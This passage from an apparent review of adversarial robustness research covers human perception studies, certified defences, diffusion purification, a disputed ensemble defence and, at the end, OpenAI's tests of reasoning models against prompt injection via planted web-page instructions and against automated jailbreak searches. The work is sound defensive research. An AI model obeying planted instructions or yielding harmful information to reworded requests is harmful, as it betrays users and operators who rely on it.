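The study shows convincingly that some of the benchmark's images are invalid and that no classifier should be expected to score 100%. But invalid images account for only 28% of the network's failures, and at least one participant recognised each of the other 1,902 images. Removing the invalid images raises both the network's score and the estimated human score by 6 points, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The correction also favours the network, because the participants examined only images that it had got wrong, and removing some of those can only raise its score.

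Invalid images may also interfere with training. Bartoldson and colleagues found one case where the ten-step training attack had made a horse look partly like a dog, but the image was still labeled "horse". If this happens often, some of the irreducible loss comes from teaching networks wrong labels, and a better training attack might lower it. The researchers suggested removing such images from training but did not test this.

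### Experiments on people

Other researchers have asked whether small, carefully chosen changes can mislead people directly. The answer matters for the standard of parity with people, because human vision is the main reason to think a fully robust classifier is possible.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer to each of ten ImageNet networks to imitate the blurring of the human eye, then computed image changes that fooled all ten at once. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Each of 38 participants saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

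Any added noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers also showed images with the same change flipped upside down. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 did worse on the attacked images than on the originals, and 22 did worse on the attacked images than on the controls. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, participants who saw an airplane altered to look like a dog to the networks chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance, so the changes carried some information about the target class that people could pick up. People with unlimited time were generally not fooled.

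*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph and were asked, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Even with changes of only 2 steps, the answers of nearly 400 people were biased in the direction that the networks predicted. But people chose the predicted image only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, while a neural network that had played no part in computing the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. When asked to name what was in an altered picture, people made few mistakes even at 16 steps.

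These two studies computed their changes against networks that were mostly not adversarially trained. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) obtained far larger effects with adversarially trained networks in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes of the same size computed against an ordinary network had almost no effect. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

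But a budget of 30 is large. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an ImageNet-sized picture, it moves each value by about 20 steps out of 255. The budget is about five times the largest ℓ2 change that the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows. Gaziv and colleagues call it a small change because random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising the picture. They also found that a change had to be about twice as strong to cause as many errors in people as in a comparable adversarially trained network.

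Evidence from the brain supports the same conclusion. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) developed a way to attack the activity of visual neurons in primates, and found the neurons about as susceptible as adversarially trained networks. This result may not extend to whole animals, because a brain can combine the signals of many neurons before it reaches an answer.

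There is also evidence that human and machine errors do not closely resemble each other. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people agreed only weakly with networks on adversarial images, and that agreement fell nearly to chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of images and the answers available. This is compatible with the work of Gaziv and colleagues, who also found that changes computed against ordinary networks hardly affect people.

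The conclusion from these experiments depends on how the correct label is defined. Gaziv and colleagues fooled people if the label is what the original photograph showed, but not if it is what people now see, because the attack turned the picture into one of a different animal. Elsayed and colleagues avoided the problem by using unhurried viewers to establish the correct label, which works only as long as those viewers still see the original class. Bartoldson and colleagues went by what people now see when they called such images invalid.

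On either reading, attacks on more robust networks produce changes that are more meaningful to people. As networks improve, attacks with a fixed budget of 8/255 will probably produce more images whose labels are in doubt, and robust accuracy will become a less reliable measure. Present evidence does not show, on either reading, that people share the weakness that made adversarial examples famous. Ordinary networks fail completely on changes that people barely respond to, and even the best adversarially trained networks do much worse than people on the images that remain valid.

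### More data without adversarial training

Most developers of large vision models do not train them adversarially, so it also matters whether ordinary models become robust as they and their training sets grow. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures in six ways: random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of overlaid geometric pattern, pasted objects, common kinds of corruption, and artistic renderings of the same classes.

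Zimmerli and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the attack altered them. On average, it fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. But developers usually train larger models on larger datasets, so each figure mixes the two effects. When they fitted both at once, the benefit of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, while the benefit of a model ten times larger was still 12.5 points.

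The quality of the data seemed to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, had an attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web did almost as well. The 36 models differ in many other ways, including architecture and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. The fitted line for model size would reach an attack success rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters, so it cannot hold for models much larger than those tested.

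These results are more encouraging than those for adversarial training, but they come from a much easier test. Zimmerli and colleagues did not use gradients, and most of their changes were the same for every model. Their study therefore measures how well models handle unusual pictures, and gives little evidence about the worst change an attacker could find. They suggest trying gradient-based attacks next.

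Even on this easier test, people did better than the models. Six participants labelled pictures covered with one of the most harmful geometric patterns, choosing among ten classes with no time limit, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every strength. At the greatest strength, the best of the five models that Zimmerli and colleagues compared with the participants misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised.

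## Defences with mathematical guarantees

The robust accuracies in the benchmark record are upper bounds. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of images that a model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no allowed change alters the answer. *LiST* (2026), a paper on one family of certified networks, uses the two bounds to bracket the true robust accuracy. If they are far apart, the network may have weaknesses that no attack has found, or the proof method may be too conservative to prove how robust the network is.

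### What a certificate proves

A certificate applies to one image, one norm and one perturbation budget. It might guarantee that no change of ℓ2 length below 0.5 alters a network's answer on a given photograph, but that answer may be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same label can be certified on all of them, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*.

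In a benchmark, researchers start from unaltered images with known labels, but a deployed system may receive an image that someone has already altered. The system can compute a certificate for that image, but adversarial examples can be certified too, and the certificate then covers a wrong answer. The model is still guaranteed to classify the altered image correctly if it would have classified the original correctly, with a certificate at the attacker's budget. The operator cannot check this condition without seeing the original.

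No useful classifier can have a certificate for every possible input. A classifier with more than one answer must switch between them somewhere, unless it may decline to answer in between, and a tiny change can flip its answer on inputs next to the switch. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2025) trained a one-variable classifier on five points, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. It classified all five correctly but placed the boundary at about 0.695, so a change of less than 0.006 flips its answer at 0.7. Moving the boundary would help that point, but inputs right next to the new boundary would then be just as easy to flip.

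### Randomized smoothing

The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into one with provable ℓ2 robustness. Others had proposed it earlier, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

1. **Add noise.** Make many copies of the image, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy.
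2. **Take a vote.** Run an ordinary network, the base classifier, on each copy. The most common label is the answer of the new, smoothed classifier.
3. **Bound the top class's probability.** Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 new ones to count how often it won. From the count they calculated p, a lower bound on the label's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. If p is not above one half, the procedure abstains.
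4. **Compute the radius.** The vote cannot change for any alteration of ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius R is about 1.16. The radius falls to 0.64 when p is 0.9 and to 0.13 when p is 0.6.

The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image, which moves when the image is altered. We know only that the base classifier gives the winning label to at least 99% of the original cloud. In the worst case, the other 1% lies beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16, so the cloud has to move that far before half of it is on the wrong side. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to networks of any size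 and design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no region larger than this ball can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

The guarantee has drawbacks. On 2019 hardware, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds and one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while an answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain by pushing an image towards a tied vote.

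The main drawback is lower accuracy. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the procedure can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ, so a larger radius requires more noise, which hides more of the picture. The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had 67% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

### Removing the noise first

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead removed the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, and gave the result to an ordinary classifier. The proof still holds because the two models together count as the base classifier. A single denoising step worked better than the usual long series, which produced sharper pictures but added details that were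 not in the original.

The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, from the results that Carlini and colleagues collected. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Year | Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | PixelDP, an earlier form of smoothing | 2.0 (44.0) | 16.0 (33.0) |
| 2019 | Cohen | 43.0 (75.0) | 49.0 (67.0) |
| 2019 | SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training | 57.6 (75.6) | 56.0 (65.0) |
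| 2022 | Boosting, which combines several networks | 60.4 (76.8) | 57.0 (65.6) |
| 2022 | Carlini | 65.5 (91.2) | 71.1 (82.8) |

Three years of specialised training methods had raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 8 percentage points, and off-the-shelf models then raised it by another 14. Clean accuracy also rose substantially, though it stayed below the 88.6% that the same ImageNet classifier reaches without noise. The gain on CIFAR-10 depends little on extra data for the classifier. A smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and then tuned on denoised images still reached 63.8%.

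The advantage disappears at large radii. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 54.3% at a radius of 1 but only 13.1% at a radius of 3, where an older method had reached 23.4%. With the noise needed for large radii, the diffusion model sometimes fills in content from another class.

Later work has mostly refined this design. *DiffSmooth* (2023) reports better certified robustness than eight earlier methods, so smoothing can do better than the 2022 figures. But *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still used the same diffusion model and ImageNet classifier, with the results of Carlini and colleagues as a baseline. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still attributes the poor accuracy of smoothed classifiers to the original difficulty, that base classifiers cannot cope with Gaussian noise.

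*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The radius is measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so the result cannot be compared directly with ℓ2 results. The method calculates how noise affects a linear approximation of the network near each image. A proof about the approximation applies to the real network only if the error between them is bounded, so I would want to see independent attacks on these models before relying on an improvement of that size.

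### Why ℓ2 certificates say little about ℓ∞ attacks

The 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet is for a much weaker attacker than the 59.56% that the best adversarially trained network achieved under attack before MeanSparse. The two figures use different norms and perturbation budgets, so they are not directly comparable.

At a corner of the usual ℓ∞ box on CIFAR-10, all 3,072 values have moved by 8/255, and the distance from the original image is

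√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

An ℓ2 certificate covers the whole box only if its radius is at least 1.74. The certificate of 1.16 in the example above covers only a box of about 5/255. To reach 1.74 with σ = 0.5, the base classifier would have to give the same label to about 99.97% of the noisy copies. Much of the resulting protection would be against changes outside the box, such as turning one black pixel white.

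A ball must have a radius of at least ε√d to contain a box of half-width ε in d dimensions, so the required radius grows with the number of pixel values. For ImageNet, with 150,528 values and a budget of 4/255 per value, the required radius is 6.1. A radius of 0.5 covers a box in which each value changes by at most a third of one colour step.

A different kind of noise does not solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise giving ℓ∞ guarantees for every base classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to d in nearly every pixel. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) likewise found that, among noise drawn independently for each value, Gaussian noise has essentially the best dependence on d.

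Cohen and colleagues observed that larger images tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise and keeps most of the picture. This could in principle offset the growth in the radius when the same scene is shown at a higher resolution. It has not done so in practice, given that the best ImageNet result in the comparison by Carlini and colleagues was 23.4% at a radius of 3, which is less than half the radius the box requires.

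### Bound propagation and certified training

For ℓ∞ budgets, researchers usually calculate bounds on the outputs of the network itself. Interval bound propagation starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel may take, then calculates lower and upper bounds on every neuron's output, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no attack within the budget can succeed.

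Interval arithmetic is quick but often far too pessimistic. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.47 and 0.53, and x₂ between 0.37 and 0.43. Two neurons both compute x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.04 and 0.16, and the network then subtracts one from the other and adds 0.05. The result is always 0.05, but interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and gives a range from −0.07 to 0.17. If the network's answer depends on whether the result is positive, the proof fails even though no attack exists. These overestimates accumulate from layer to layer in deeper networks.

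Developers therefore train networks for which the intervals stay narrow. Certified training computes the loss from the worst values that the intervals allow, so lowering the loss also makes the network easier to verify. Training with tighter bounds has produced worse networks, apparently because tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. Most recent methods combine the interval loss with adversarial training. After training, a slower program called a complete verifier splits the difficult cases into smaller ones until it finds a proof, finds an adversarial example or runs out of time.

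Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) show the trade-off involved in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They adversarially trained a seven-layer "teacher" network, then trained a "student" of the same design to match the teacher's outputs while keeping its intervals narrow. The figures are percentages for CIFAR-10.

| ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
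|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6 | 42.0 | about 0 |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

At 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.8% and 36.7%. No adversarially trained network has bounds this tight. But the student loses 20 points of clean accuracy to get these bounds, and it is less robust than the teacher against the best available attacks. The teacher's "about 0" is rough, because it means only that the verifier failed to prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each.

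At this budget, the method has hardly improved since Gowal and colleagues introduced it in 2018. With careful tuning, their original version certifies 35.3%, half a point less than the student. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods with equal effort and concluded that progress at larger budgets had stalled. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, which inflates the results, so differences of half a point mean little. At 2/255, however, certified accuracy has risen from 56.0% for the original method to 65.1%.

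Researchers have compared verifiers in a regular competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020, but better verifiers would probably not change this much. A verifier can only prove robustness that a network already has. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100, the total time for one method at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the best achievable combinations of clean and certified accuracy stayed the same.

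### Lipschitz networks

A third approach limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than K times that distance. Suppose the gap between the top class's score and the runner-up's has Lipschitz constant 1. If that gap is 0.6 on some image, no change to the image of length below 0.6 can change the predicted class. Computing this certificate takes one run of the network without added noise, and the result does not depend on a confidence level.

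A small K is hard to find for a deep network. The constants of successive layers multiply, so twenty layers that can each double a distance give a bound of about a million, and the certified radius is then practically zero. The real constant may be much smaller, but one cannot tell from the product. Designers avoid this problem with layers that preserve distances, as a rotation does, so that the product stays at 1. However, no layer can then amplify a small difference between two images, and ordinary networks rely on this to separate similar classes. Lipschitz networks have therefore had trouble fitting even their training data.

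The leading recent example is *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which trains distance-preserving layers with less computation and can therefore use far more of them. With generated images added to the training set, its CIFAR-10 network has 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.14), up from about 63% for networks of this kind in 2021. At a radius of 108/255 (0.42), its certified accuracy is 55.8%.

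On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter network has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255 and a clean accuracy of 57.0%. An earlier network with 86 million parameters had already certified 40.7% at that radius, although it used generated images and theirs did not. The improvement at a radius of 1 is clearer, from 14.2% to 22.4%. Smoothing with a diffusion model had certified 54.3% at the same radius four years earlier, but it needed 10,000 noisy copies of each image and its guarantee is only probabilistic.

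The most encouraging result comes from increasing network size. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues increased the number of parameters sixteenfold, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2 points, with no sign of levelling off. Larger networks also need more training images. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, a larger network had lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii because of robust overfitting, which also occurs in adversarial training.

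### Whether certificates are catching up

Only two of the standard settings, both on CIFAR-10, allow a fair comparison with the empirical record, because the others use a different norm or perturbation budget.

| Norm and budget | Best certified accuracy found | Best accuracy under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.4% | 73.7% | 33 points |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 65.5% | 87.3% | 22 points |

SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz network that does unusually well in this one setting, achieved the 40.4%. Smoothing does not improve on this. The best CIFAR-10 result that Carlini and colleagues list at an ℓ2 radius of 1 is 39.8%, and covering the ℓ∞ box would require a radius of 1.74, where accuracy can only be lower.

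Under ℓ∞, certified accuracy is falling further behind the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack. The original interval method, as later tuned, is about 9 points below the 44.0% of the first adversarially trained network, and the gap between the two approaches is now 33 points. Most of the difference comes from scale. Melis and colleagues found a gap of only 6 points between a teacher network's accuracy under attack and its student's certified accuracy when both had the same small design. Adversarial training then gained about 30 points from larger networks and hundreds of millions of generated images. Interval methods have benefited less, partly because their errors grow with depth.

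Under ℓ2, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose by more than 22 points between 2019 and 2022, and Lipschitz networks were still improving in 2026. Since these methods can use larger models and more data, I expect the ℓ2 gap to narrow further. That would be progress towards the standard of proven robustness within a fixed budget, but mostly at budgets that are small even for this research.

### What certificates cannot cover

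A proof covers only the changes that researchers specify in advance. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover a rotation or a sideways shift. Researchers can write a formula for rotations and certify those separately, but they have no formula that covers every change that preserves an image's content.

A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a certifier whose code has been proved correct, unlike the programs behind the leading results. On MNIST, its certified accuracy was only 0.3 points below the best result from an unverified program. On CIFAR-10, the simpler networks used with it were about 30 points behind the most advanced ones.

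Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help an attacker who can see them. If the certified radius is 0.3, for example, the attacker knows there is no need to search any closer than that. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that operators who hear the word "guaranteed" will drop other protections, which would leave a system less secure than one with no certificate.

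## Defences that do extra computation at test time

Randomized smoothing gets its guarantee by running a network many times on each image. Several other defences also use extra computation on every input, but without a proof of robustness. They leave the classifier largely unchanged and instead clean up the image first, combine many predictions, or have a language model reason for longer before it answers. Developers can add some of these defences to an existing model without retraining it. But without a proof, researchers can only measure robustness by attacking the defence, and randomness and long iterative computations make these defences unusually hard to attack properly.

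### Diffusion purification

The best-known method of this kind is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It puts a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier.

1. **Add noise.** Shrink the image's values slightly and add random Gaussian noise z: x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z.
2. **Remove the noise.** Run the diffusion model's usual denoising process from that point, in many small steps.
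3. **Classify.** Give the result to the classifier.

At the CIFAR-10 setting, α is about 0.9, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 40 colour steps out of 255. That is five times the largest change the usual budget allows an attacker to make. The noise should drown out the attacker's pattern, and the diffusion model then restores a picture like those it was trained on.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of attacked and clean images more alike, but noise also destroys the images' content. In their tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as they added more noise, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

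In its first tests, DiffPure outperformed adversarial training. On 512 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, it kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture trained without extra data. On ImageNet, it led by about 3 percentage points with one common architecture. The diffusion model was trained without attacked images, so its protection might also extend to unforeseen attacks. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that the method was too slow for real-time use.

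In hindsight, one of their experiments looks like a warning. When they removed the randomness from the denoising stage, clean accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness made the defence stronger. But randomness also makes gradients noisier, so the attack may have worked less well on the random version.

### Lower figures under stronger attacks

An attacker who wants the gradient of the whole defence has to compute it through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate results can take more memory than a processor has. Nie and colleagues avoided this memory problem with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. The method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate in practice.

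Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients directly through a shortened denoising process instead of using the adjoint method, and averaged them over 20 random draws. This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used adjoint gradients. AutoAttack, the standard test for ordinary classifiers, reduced accuracy only to 63.60% even with the direct gradients, so it missed many of the errors that the first attack found.

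Other purifiers lost even more. Their developers had usually tested them with the shortcut that defeats rounding, which computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. The figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

| Purifier | With the shortcut | With gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5 | 46.8 |
| ADP | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 |
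| DISCO | 47.2 | 0.0 |

GDMP is similar to DiffPure but steers the denoising so that the result stays close to the input image, which also preserves more of the attack. Lee and Kim found that the steering raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. One form of steering raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8% but lowered robust accuracy from 38.4% to 6.9%.

With a larger classifier, Nie and colleagues had reported a score of 71.29% for DiffPure, and Lee and Kim 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) lowers it again, to 45.83%. An undefended classifier's accuracy is near zero, so purification does provide some protection, but only about as much as the first adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had in 2017.

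Lee and Kim also designed a better purifier, which adds and removes noise eight times. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.8%, about 10 points below adversarial training with the same architecture. Each run takes 470 denoising steps and the method averages ten runs, so classifying one small image takes 4,700 passes through the diffusion model. On ImageNet, the purifier reached 42.2%, against 39.1% for the best of three adversarially trained networks of the same modest size. The much larger AdvXL network, which was adversarially trained and uses no purifier, has a reported robust accuracy of 71% at the same perturbation budget.

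Purification does not reliably make adversarially trained networks more robust either. Nie and colleagues had reported that the two defences worked better together. But under the stronger attack, one of Gowal and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had 69.0% accuracy by itself, 58.2% behind a purifier, and 53.0% behind a purifier that used more noise.

### Purification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still proposing purifiers, which remain difficult to evaluate. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) names the models' internal randomness and the heavy computation needed for full gradients as the main obstacles. According to *Auto-ART*, Kassis and colleagues found that programs for testing diffusion purifiers had been computing incorrect gradients, and released a tool, DiffBreak, to correct the errors. Some published scores are therefore probably too high,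 including some from evaluations that appeared to use full gradients.

*NADD* (2026) proposes another diffusion purifier. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) purifies images without a diffusion model. Its method shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, then rebuilds it at increasing resolution by solving an optimisation problem. Lin and colleagues report average robust accuracy 26.45% higher than adversarial training across several kinds of budget, and 9.39% higher than other purifiers across several attacks.

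The history of DiffPure is a reason to be cautious about these numbers. Lin and colleagues argue that their method is harder for existing attacks to break because it has no fixed parameters, but the same attacks also struggle against defences that mask their gradients. They average neighbouring pixels because this makes an attacker's changes look more like ordinary noise, which they confirmed on 512 attacked images. However, an attacker who knows about the averaging could choose changes that survive it. For example, if four neighbouring pixel values all change by 8 steps in the same direction, so does their average.

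### A disputed ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) described a defence inspired by human vision that appeared to match the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. A person's eyes constantly make tiny movements and see sharply only near the centre of the visual field. The brain recognises an object from this stream of shifted and blurred views, whereas a standard classifier receives one sharp, still picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought this difference might help explain why people resist adversarial examples.

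Their classifier receives four versions of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, each with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. It also combines predictions from many layers of the network. When an attack changes the last layer's prediction for a picture of a dog to "car", the predictions from the middle layers usually remain "dog".

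Averaging the layers' scores would let an attacker change the classification by fooling one layer badly enough. Suppose two layers score "dog" 3 points above "car", and the attacker makes a third score "car" 20 points above "dog". The average puts "car" ahead by 4.7 points, but the median still puts "dog" ahead by 3. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used a formula based on this idea, called CrossMax, which first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate.

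The strongest version combined three such networks. Under a form of AutoAttack meant for random defences, it scored 71.88% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. The best adversarially trained network at the time scored 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Adding some adversarial training raised the combined network's scores to 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100. Attacks on the networks also produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took as a sign of real robustness.

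Both CIFAR-10 scores came from only 128 test images, so the sampling error is 7 or 8 points either way, and the 4-point lead over the record of 73.71% could be chance. The results list a lower accuracy, 68.75%, after the individual attacks that made up the test. For a smaller network, the accuracy was 64.06% overall and 44.53% after the individual attacks. If the classifier were fixed, its accuracy on the combined test could never be higher than its accuracy after any one of the attacks. A random classifier may classify the same image differently the second time, which would explain the difference.

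In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr (2024) designed an adaptive attack on the defence and concluded that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions masked the gradients. The first version of the paper reported that the attack reduced accuracy to almost zero.

That result was wrong because of an error in the attackers' code, which Fort described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The largest change from the original was 8/255 after one round, about 16/255 after two and about 24/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255 after the default 20 rounds. The attackers acknowledged the mistake and corrected their paper.

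| Evaluation at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, without adversarial training | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, with oversized changes | near zero | near zero |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrected | 11% | 14% |
| Fort's preliminary result, with a larger model | not given | over 20% |

The corrected attack still breaks the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, reducing its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11%, about what a classifier would get by giving every image the same label. But that version was the publicly released demonstration model, which is weaker than the models behind the headline scores. Fort's figure comes from a larger network that combines all 54 of its layers. The two CIFAR-100 results may also be closer than they look, because Zhang and colleagues used only 100 images, and their measured 14% is compatible with a true value as high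 as 22%.

Both sides therefore agree that the first attack was faulty and that a correctly limited attack does a lot of damage. They still disagree about how robust the larger models are, and no independent test seems to have settled this.

Fort also questions whether all the remaining errors are real mistakes. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. The audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the model. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images do change their apparent class, but two pictures cannot show how often this happens. If 28% of the ensemble's errors were invalid, as with the CIFAR-10 record network, the corrected CIFAR-100 figure would rise from 14% to only about 18%.

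The ensemble may well be somewhat robust, but on the available evidence it is much less robust than adversarially trained models. The episode also shows that a flawed attack can make a defence look too weak, as well as too strong.

### Longer reasoning in language models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can make them write more or fewer steps. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes these models harder to attack. They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with no adversarial training for the tasks.

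In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7. In another task, the model answered a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output a particular word. These tasks have clear rules, so it is clear whether an attack succeeded.

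In most of these tests, stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of any given strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. On the web-page task, the rate reached zero in most settings. Sometimes the rate rose at first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to carry out a complicated instruction such as multiplying the answer by 7.

Longer reasoning also improved the OpenAI model's accuracy on adversarially altered photographs. This was a weak test of robustness, because other researchers had computed the images to fool Google's Bard, without using the OpenAI model's gradients. The OpenAI model's accuracy also improved on the unaltered photographs.

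More reasoning helped much less when the rules were unclear. Zaremba and colleagues gave an automated attacker a list of harmful requests and let it search for any wording that would elicit relevant information. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. They attributed this to the scoring, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, and answering the new version might not break any rule. This is a reasonable explanation of the examples they give, but real misuse often involves information with both harmless and harmful uses, so the tasks where longer reasoning failed are closer to real misuse than the arithmetic tasks are.

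Zaremba and colleagues say that to behave safely under attack, a model must distinguish its instructions from the data it is given, someone must have written adequate rules, and the model must know those rules and apply them to unfamiliar cases. They acknowledge that their evidence concerns only the last requirement.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

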